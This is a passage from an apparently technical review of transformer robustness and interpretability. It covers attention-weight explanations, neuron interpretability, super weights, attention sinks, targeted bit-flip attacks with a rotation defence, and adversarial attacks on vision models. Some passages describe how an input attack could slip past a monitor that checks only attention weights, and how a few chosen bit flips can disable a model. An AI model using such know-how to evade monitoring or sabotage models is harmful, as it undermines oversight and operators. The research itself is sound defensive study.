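Reading attention weights takes much less work than any of these interventions, but researchers have long disagreed about how useful it is. Mondal and Jagtap summarise an influential critique by Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with other measures of importance on several language tasks. The weights often agreed poorly with gradients, for example. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones, and found some that focused on entirely different tokens yet hardly changed the prediction.

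Many different sets of attention weights can give the same result. If a transformer head covers 1,000 tokens and each value vector has 64 entries, the weights must sum to one, so 999 of them can vary freely. Keeping the head's output the same imposes at most 64 conditions, which leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change without altering the output. If many tokens have similar value vectors, the weights can change drastically with little effect on the output.

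Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, and that alternative weights are a fair comparison only if a trained model could produce them. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each input separately while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different weights. They found such models, but a simpler model that had to rely on the new weights performed worse than one that relied on the original weights. This suggests that the original weights contained information about the task, though it does not make them a complete explanation.

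Both papers mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In a deep transformer, earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, so a large weight on "bank" may reflect information from "boat". Mondal and Jagtap describe a partial remedy called attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace influence back to the input tokens. Rollout agreed with the model's predictions better than raw weights did, but it ignores the non-linear functions in the feed-forward layers.

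The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter implies that an attacker who can change only the input is limited to attention weights that the trained model can produce, so some of the alternatives that Jain and Wallace constructed may be out of reach. But changing the input also changes the value vectors. A head can therefore keep the same attention weights and still pass on different information, and a monitor that checks only those weights would not detect the change.

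### Studying one part of the model

Researchers often make the problem tractable by leaving out part of the model. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studies how attention heads help to represent harmful requests. Its equation for a head omits layer normalisation, and it lists the omission of feed-forward layers as a limitation of the method. These simplifications are sensible because they let the team trace contributions through the heads by matrix multiplication. However, they leave out normalisation and feed-forward neurons, the two mechanisms of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda identified, so the analysis can miss that effect.

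A vulnerability score for each layer can have the same blind spot. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerTracer*, masked and added noise to the attention output of one layer at a time in four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each layer by how far the model's final probabilities moved from the originals, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

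JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the disturbance, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The first and last layers were much more vulnerable than the middle ones in the smallest model, but the scores were more even across layers in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

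Random disturbances suited Wu and colleagues' purpose, which was to simulate the effect of training some layers and freezing others, but an attacker would choose the most harmful direction. The scores also cover only attention outputs. In the experiments from *Model Medicine*, the most critical component of a Llama model was its first feed-forward layer, which a test like this could not have found. Each score is also a total effect, so a low one may mean that the layer contributes little or that later layers compensate well.

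Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, disturbed attention and feed-forward layers separately. They trained 19 small models on true-or-false questions and then applied dropout while the models were answering, 100 times per question. The "memory" questions asked whether an answer to a question about a short passage was correct, and the "reasoning" questions asked whether a sentence was the right continuation of a scene. These are the average accuracies:

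| Dropout rate in attention | Dropout rate in feed-forward layers | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Heavy dropout in the feed-forward layers harmed memory somewhat more than heavy dropout in attention. Adding attention dropout to the feed-forward dropout lowered accuracy by only another half a point, but accuracy was already almost down to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much attention matters once the feed-forward layers are failing, or whether the two kinds of damage reinforce each other.

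Caiado and Hahsler also suggest that reasoning is more robust than memory because dropout barely changed reasoning accuracy. But the models were at chance on the reasoning questions even without dropout, so this result is not evidence of robustness. The same dropout rate can also disturb attention and feed-forward layers by different amounts, and a stronger comparison would have to match the size of the disturbance. The Hydra experiments avoid some of these problems by measuring both kinds of layer on the same scale in one model. They show that the relative importance of attention and feed-forward layers changes with depth.

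### Neurons may be more separable than they seemed

A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer. It computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. According to Anthropic (2023), the common view was that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks called sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

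Several studies in 2026 questioned whether this extra step is necessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with these learned features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further and argued that researchers had misread the field's original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

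Cammarata's essay proposes that many neurons appear to mix several jobs because they developed gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

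The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with many experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description alone undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

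In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining neurons' outputs as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" in both.

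This is good evidence that feed-forward layers can be interpreted, but it doesn't make testing one component at a time reliable. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons were related to the fact, so an analyst can interpret them, but switching off just one would usually reveal little. Switching off one of several interchangeable heads also usually reveals little, even though each head's role may be clear.

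The number of active neurons also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Twenty times as many neurons form about 400 times as many pairs. Most of those pairs may not interact strongly, but analysts still have to find the ones that do.

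### Would readable neurons make an attack predictable?

The best evidence that tests on single components might identify the responsible one comes from a further experiment by Tigges and colleagues. Using only the descriptions, they could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore remain useful for text outside the ordinary range, where attackers operate. An attacker could also use them to find text that drives a chosen neuron to an extreme.

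Bushnaq and colleagues, another team at Goodfire, hand-edited the parts of their four-layer model's weights involved in predicting emotions. The model's behaviour changed as they had predicted. This is a more demanding test than describing a component, because the prediction has to hold after every later layer has processed the effects of the edit. However, the model has only 67 million parameters, and the researchers chose the edit themselves.

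To predict an attack, an analyst also has to know which neurons will be active together and how strongly. With a description of the neuron in the earlier two-token example, the analyst would know which threshold matters, which is an improvement on tests that give the neuron a score of zero. The analyst still wouldn't know which inputs cross the threshold, because that depends on the attention head.

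The sparsity results are similarly limited because the 2.9% increase in loss is an average. As with GPT-2 XL without normalisation, a small average change can include severe failures on a few sequences. An attacker might use some of the weak activations that barely affect the average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters notes that one original reason for studying a model's mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Accurate descriptions of neurons on ordinary text do not yet make that possible.

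Neurons are already useful for more limited security tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. These detectors generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Tests using neurons suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods examined hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. These tasks require informative neurons, but nobody has to predict how all the components will interact.

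Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same practical direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long focused on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations and investigating what caused specific incidents. Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent problems with current models, so it does not show that the older programme has failed.

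## Can one feed-forward weight disable a whole model?

Self-repair makes many attention heads look dispensable. A few feed-forward weights are the opposite, because the rest of the model cannot make up for losing even one of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, which is close to guessing. On a task that asks for the last word of a passage, it fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. A model with a perplexity of 100 does as badly as one that picks at random among 100 equally likely tokens.)

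The weight's size doesn't explain this. When Yu and colleagues kept it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08. They call weights like the one they kept "super weights". Most of the models they examined have one to three, and none has more than six. All are in feed-forward layers, mostly early ones, in the matrix that writes the layer's result to the residual stream.

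### How one weight affects every later layer

The chain of events starts in attention, where a decoder's first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors. Averaging reduces variance, and the mean of n independent vectors has 1/n of their variance. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, fed random tokens to Llama-2-7B and found that the vectors varied far more at the first position than at later ones.

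An early feed-forward layer then amplifies this unusual vector. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the layer responsible in Llama 2 7B is the second of 32. It is gated, so it multiplies two projections of the same vector, and for the affected entries of the residual stream its output is roughly

λ (s · x)²

where x is the normalised vector, s is a trigger direction of length 1, and λ is a very large factor. Because of the square, a vector whose cosine with s is 0.9 produces 81 times as much output as one whose cosine is 0.1. The result is a massive activation, a value in the residual stream far larger than the rest. A super weight is one of the numbers that make λ so large, and removing it from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%.

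Almost any token triggers the effect if it comes first. The first token attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear function to it in every text. This function turns most vectors towards s. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position. Full stops and line breaks sometimes produce them later in a text, because early attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves.

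The massive activation stays in the residual stream because the layers that follow add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries. One or a few layers near the end of the model then add a value of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels it.

In between, normalisation turns the first token's vector into nearly a constant. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, where one is 2,000 and the rest are 1. Its root mean square is about 31.3, and dividing by that turns the large entry into 63.97 and the others into 0.03. If the large entry were 4,000 instead, it would become 63.99. Whatever the first token was, later attention layers receive almost the same vector and compute almost the same key from it.

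Many heads learn queries that match this key, which makes the first token an attention sink, a token that draws much of the attention regardless of its meaning. A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to contribute. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) notes that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

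Li and colleagues tested the start of this chain by intervening on a token later in the text. The token became a new sink when they blocked it from attending to any earlier token. It also became a sink when they exaggerated how far its attention output differed from the average, but not when they only increased the output vector's length.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, locate the whole rise in one layer. In Qwen3-4B, normalisation before the seventh feed-forward layer enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and that layer then amplifies it much further. But Sun and colleagues list two such layers for Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the rise happens in several stages in Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B.

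### What is lost with the weight

Yu and colleagues tested whether the massive activation accounts for all the damage by removing the super weight but restoring the massive activation where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, which they count as recovering 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores in their table match the original model's to the second decimal place, possibly through a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is about 31%. Perplexity was still 721. Much of the damage must therefore come from something other than the loss of the massive activation. Some may come through the other tokens, since the super weight affects the same entry of the residual stream at every position.

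Larger models have similar weak points. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, looked for the neurons that respond most strongly to the first token in one early feed-forward layer. They set the input weights of the top five to zero, then did the reverse and kept only those five:

| Model | Measure | Original | Without the five neurons | With only the five neurons in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
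| Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | 8.2 | 123 | 21 |
| | Accuracy | 73.0% | 39.4% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Perplexity | 5.4 | 7,707 | 6.9 |
| | Accuracy | 80.1% | 38.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Perplexity | 3.6 | 1,135 | 5.8 |
| | Accuracy | 81.3% | 38.1% | 76.4% |

In the largest model, the five neurons' input weights are about 0.00004% of the total. Disabling these five neurons hurt the model's performance far more than disabling thousands of the layer's other neurons.

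Mixtral, whose feed-forward layers each consist of eight experts, was less fragile. In the critical layer, its router sends the first token almost entirely to one expert. Oh and colleagues had to disable 50 of that expert's neurons to cause a considerable decline in performance, and even then the model did not break down completely. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of whole experts also play a pivotal role in the open models it studied.

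### A replication and a disputed failure

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on five models, using the weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. All five models collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers removed only one weight from Mistral-7B, but between two and six from each of the other models.

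Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and found no measurable effect. Whether these models have super weights is still unknown, because super weights are often not the largest ones. The experiment therefore cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. The original study found super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's input and output, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that size alone is not enough to identify them.

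The same team also trained only the most prominent weights and froze the rest. Whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192, accuracy on school science questions fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although the team ran this control only once. Most of the trained weights were not super weights in the original sense, since OLMo-1B has only two. Still, the result suggests that adjusting only a damaged model's most important weights may not repair it.

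### Do feed-forward layers cause attention sinks?

Two experiments seem to give opposite answers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only what the first feed-forward layer of LLaMA3 8B adds at the first token. In the layers with attention sinks, 85% to 100% of heads normally give that token at least 30% of their attention on average. After the deletion, none did. The token's vector also shrank from about 100 times the length of the others to at most twice their length.

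The experiment left softmax and position intact, so those two alone are not enough to produce the sinks in this model. But it doesn't prove that the deleted first layer creates the massive activation. Oh and colleagues trace it in Llama-3-8B to the second feed-forward layer. Removing the first layer's contribution may therefore have worked indirectly, by leaving the second layer without the input that triggers the activation.

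Sun and colleagues asked a different question: would sinks still develop if the model had a different design from the start? They trained a series of models, based on a Llama-style design with 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio in their results indicates how common sinks are among the heads:

| Design or training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
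| Standard, with gated feed-forward layers | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Feed-forward layers without the gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single matrix in place of each feed-forward layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers in place of all feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalisation after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
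| Trained to predict only tokens after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks require neither feed-forward layers nor massive activations. They developed even without any feed-forward layers, and extra normalisation made the activations much smaller but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. The last row shows enormous activations with few sinks.

The two sets of results are compatible. Softmax makes attention sinks useful to heads, and models learn some way to produce them during training. In the standard design, they usually do so through an early feed-forward layer, and removing that layer after a model has learned to rely on it eliminates the sinks. A model trained without the layer learns to produce sinks another way.

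By the test proposed earlier, the sink is architectural, because it returns when a model is retrained. The position of the super weight, however, is learned, since Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B have nearly the same design but have their super weights in different layers. A good model needs neither massive activations nor sinks. In the same series of experiments, a learned gate on the output of attention removed nearly all of both without raising perplexity.

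### Why most corrupted models still work

These experiments deleted weights, but faulty memory usually alters them. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) simulated this in models that store each weight as an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, which is then multiplied by a scale. Flipping the bit worth 1 changes a stored 3 to 2, while flipping the bit worth −128 changes it to −125.

In each trial, every bit of the attention and feed-forward weights had a 0.03% chance of flipping. In OPT-125M, a small language model with a normal perplexity of about 25, this flips about 200,000 of some 680 million bits. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 pushed it above 100. The larger models had 1,000 trials each:

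| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 5.2% | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | about 32,500 |

A model can survive 200,000 errors in most trials and collapse in a few because the damage from each error depends on which weight it hits. The damage from one flip is the change in the weight multiplied by the activation that the weight multiplies. Most activations are small, and many small independent errors partly cancel one another, but a few entries of a layer's input are always large. Liu and Chen traced some of the OPT-125M failures and found individual flips that could break the model. The affected weights all multiplied the same input entry, which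 reached about 6 while the entries around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip does about 30 times as much damage there as elsewhere.

Very few such bits are needed to produce the observed failure rate. If K bits are each fatal on their own and every bit flips independently with probability r, the chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^K

With r = 0.0003 and P = 0.052, K is about 178 bits for OPT-125M, so one random flip would have about a one-in-four-million chance of being fatal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same formula gives about 115 bits out of 52 billion. These estimates are rough because they ignore flips that do harm only in combination. But they show why redundancy on average offers little protection against a well-informed attacker, who would not flip bits at random.

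Setting a super weight to zero removes a signal that later layers rely on, whereas these fatal flips add a large false signal. They are different kinds of weak point, so they need to be listed separately.

### Choosing a single bit

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, examined flips that someone has chosen deliberately. They took five methods for selecting bits and had each propose 64 in each of three language models. They flipped the bits one at a time in software, restoring the model after each test. Then they flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models built on these language models, without a new search. These are the results for the most damaging method in each case:

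| Language model | Bits that raised perplexity to 1,000 or more | Bits that cut accuracy by at least half | Same, in the vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 of 64 | 62 of 64 | 62 to 63 of 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 5 to 6 of 64 |

Llama-2-7B appears much more robust than Mistral-7B when measured by accuracy, mostly because the threshold counts only losses of at least half. The questions have four options, so guessing alone scores about 25%. Falling to that level is a relative loss of 47% for Llama-2-7B, which normally scores 47.1%, and 61% for Mistral-7B, which normally scores 64.1%. The vision-language models answer in their own words, so they have no such floor, and in those models all 64 Llama-2 bits cut accuracy by at least half.

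The results also depend heavily on how the bits were selected. With another method, none of the 64 bits lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by as much as 10%. The method that did the most damage to the other two models did almost none to Gemma-2-2B, where a different method found the three harmful bits. Someone who tried only the first method would have wrongly concluded that no single flip can break Gemma-2-2B.

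Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a fault. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the bits that one method chose made the model give the same answer to more than half the questions, while accuracy fell by less than 10%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 may be less vulnerable because its activations have different outliers. This is plausible because Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output as well as its input. Sun and colleagues found that adding output normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 in their experiments. But the three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

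### Which part is the most fragile?

Different studies point to different parts of the model:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where they looked | Most fragile part found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One weight, set to zero | Weights linked to spikes in feed-forward layers | Output matrix of a feed-forward layer, usually an early one |
| Oh and colleagues | Input weights of a few neurons, set to zero | One early feed-forward layer per model | The neurons that respond most to the first token |
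| Liu and Chen | One bit | Attention and feed-forward matrices | A feed-forward matrix in OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-7B, an attention value matrix in Llama-2-7B |

The studies disagree partly because they examined different components. Yu and colleagues' search method covers only the output matrices of feed-forward layers, so it could not have found a critical attention weight. Liu and Chen excluded the embedding table, the learned scales in normalisation and the scales of the stored integers. The study of GPU soft errors described earlier included normalisation, which was the least vulnerable component.

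The number format also affects how much damage a bit flip can do. Liu and Chen gave each row of a matrix its own scale, so the worst flip changes a weight by about as much as the largest weight in its row. Wang and colleagues used one scale for the whole matrix, so the worst flip changes any weight by about as much as the largest weight in the matrix, and a single outlier makes flips more dangerous throughout. In floating-point formats, which store an exponent, one flip can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. Far more weights could then disable the model, and their location would matter less.

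How robust a model appears can depend on the measure. When Subramanian and colleagues removed OLMo-7B's super weights, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model answers those questions by ranking the right option first among four, which it can often do even after losing the ability to write.

None of this fully explains the differences between models. Liu and Chen used the same number format and measure throughout, yet the fatal flip was in a feed-forward matrix in two models and in an attention matrix in the third. *Model Medicine* used a single kind of ablation and found a different critical layer in Llama than in Qwen. But Liu and Chen report the position of only one fatal flip per model, and each model probably has others elsewhere. Testing all the matrices of several models in several formats would show how much depends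 on the model itself.

### Spreading out the large activations

If fatal flips depend on a few large activations, spreading those activations over many entries should make the flips less harmful. The defence that Liu and Chen propose, Rotated Robustness, does this with an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

X contains the layer's inputs and W its weights. Since QQᵀ is the identity, the layer computes the same result as before, apart from rounding. In two dimensions, a suitable Q turns the input (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24). Each further round of mixing doubles the number of entries that share the value and divides the value by √2. In Llama-2-7B, the fatal flip affected a weight that multiplied an input of up to 9.44. Spread over all 4,096 entries, that input contributes about 0.15 to each. Contributions from several inputs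 can add up in one entry, so some rotated activations may still be large.

The method first runs the model on ordinary text to find which inputs become large, then mixes those the most. It multiplies the weights by Qᵀ once in advance and rotates the activations each time the model runs. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to inputs at random, perplexity in Llama-2-7B after 100 targeted flips was about 181,000, compared with 5.3 when the method assigned it.

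With the defence, the four larger models had no failures in 1,000 random-flip trials each, and perplexity never exceeded 16. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 3.4% of trials without the defence. For the models that originally failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials, the low maximum perplexity is better evidence of improvement than the absence of failures, which is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

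The team also ran a targeted attack, with a new search for each defended model. Without a defence, all eight models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, OPT-125M passed it at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six stayed below it for all 100. These results depend on the settings. With less mixing, SmolLM2-360M's perplexity after 100 flips was about 3.4 million instead of 33.

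In another test, the attacker knows the defence completely and wants to reproduce one of the original fatal flips. With the defence in place, that takes 1,906 flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. Liu and Chen point out that an attacker could instead look for a different fault that suits the rotated weights, so these numbers are not a lower limit. Such an adaptive attack would be a more demanding test.

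QuaRot, an earlier rotation designed to help compress models, resisted random flips about as well as the new method. Under targeted attack, it failed after fewer flips in the three smallest models, but reproducing the original faults took even more flips than with the new method. So most of the protection seems to come from rotation in general, while the new method's special assignment mainly helps small models and saves time.

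The new method adds 0.1% to 0.6% to the storage a model needs. On an Nvidia H200 processor, reading a prompt took 5% to 14% longer, and generating each token took 0.5% to 10% longer. The defence does not protect embeddings, the learned scales in normalisation or the scales of the stored integers. An attacker could target these instead, and corrupting one integer scale alters a whole group of weights.

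### Finding the damaged block

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes two ways for operators to locate a fault. If a clean copy of the model is available, the method runs both models on the same input and compares their internal activations to find the block where they diverge. It then checks only that block, down to the individual bit, and restores the correct values. This avoids comparing every weight, which is slow for a large model.

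Without a clean copy, the method multiplies the contribution of one block at a time by eight factors α between 0.6 and 1.4. It then adds up how much the prediction loss changes:

sensitivity of block i = Σ |loss(i, α) − original loss|

A block whose total is far above the typical value counts as faulty. For a model with 32 blocks, this takes 256 test runs, plus one for the original loss. The method identifies the block but not the weight, so the remedy is also cruder, because the operator reduces everything the block adds to the stream, including what is still correct. If several blocks are damaged, the method marks the worst one, neutralises it and repeats the search.

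The version without a clean copy compares each block with the other blocks, not with its own behaviour before the fault. But the ablations in *Model Medicine* showed that healthy blocks also differ greatly in importance, so one that the whole model depends on could look faulty. Turning it down would cause the kind of damage the operator wanted to repair. Recording every block's sensitivity before deployment would reduce this risk and require storing only one number per block.

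## What do attacks on inputs show about where transformers are weak?

An attacker who cannot reach the stored weights has to attack through the input. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from image classifiers. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, slide small filters over the picture, so each layer combines only neighbouring points. Researchers first used input attacks to test whether transformers are more robust than these networks, and the answer changed as the experiments improved.

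### Early reports of greater robustness

In 2021 several teams reported that transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested publicly available models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the transformer ViT-S/16 had a robust accuracy (the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack) of 48.1%, compared with 13.2% for a version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found transformers more robust, using 1,000 photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that, in a toy task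 with striped images, fooling a small transformer took changes 2.2 to 3.5 times as large as those needed to fool a convolutional network of similar size.

Shao and colleagues proposed that convolutional networks rely more than transformers do on fine detail, such as edges and thin lines, which an attacker can alter almost invisibly. They tested this by filtering the attacks. When only the fine detail of each attack remained, raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced robust accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3% for the ResNet and from 66.3% to 33.4% for the transformer ViT-B/16. When only the coarse part remained, both models lost about 16 points.

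These early results had two weaknesses. First, saving the image would round away a change of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one of the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary image file stores per colour. At 0.005, just over one level, the robust accuracy of ViT-S/16 was 0.5%. Second, the models differed in size and training. ViT-S/16 had about twice as many weights as the ResNet and had learned from 14 million extra images. Even within one design, ViT-B/16, a different training procedure raised robust accuracy from 39.8% to 59.8%.

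### More equal training removed the gap

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares two models of similar size, the transformer DeiT-S and ResNet-50. Both trained on the same photographs for 100 passes and reached about 77% accuracy. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 22.1% for the transformer and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At the more usual limit of 4/255, or four brightness levels, both models scored zero.

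The team then used adversarial training, which attacks the training images afresh at each step so that the model learns to resist. These are the results at four brightness levels:

| Model | Non-linear function | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Transformers use it in their feed-forward layers, so the nine-point lead came from those layers rather than from attention. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to GELU's smoothness, since the kink in ReLU makes adversarial training less effective.

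The training was still not identical. ResNet-50 kept its own optimiser because its adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under a short gradient attack, but this rose to about 44% when the team introduced the distortions of its training images gradually. This change to the schedule affected accuracy far more than the choice between the two designs did. Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned models because a shared recipe may suit one design better. Their approach helps someone choose a model to download, but it cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

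Bai and colleagues found the same pattern with an attack that pastes textured patches over up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was trained on images with pasted-in pieces of other images. The transformer kept its advantage on unusual but unaltered photographs, scoring 12.2% on one difficult collection, compared with 6.3% for ResNet-50 with the best training recipe the team found. The transformer design may well help with unfamiliar scenes without helping against an attacker.

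### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Recent work no longer assumes that transformers have an advantage. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, describe vision transformers as at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list results for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 photographs, again at four brightness levels:

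| Model | Type | Weights (millions) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The last two models make the fairest comparison because their sizes and training are similar. Their results differ by 22 images, which may be partly chance. Their designs have also converged. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation and GELU, both taken from transformers, while Swin limits attention to small windows of the image.

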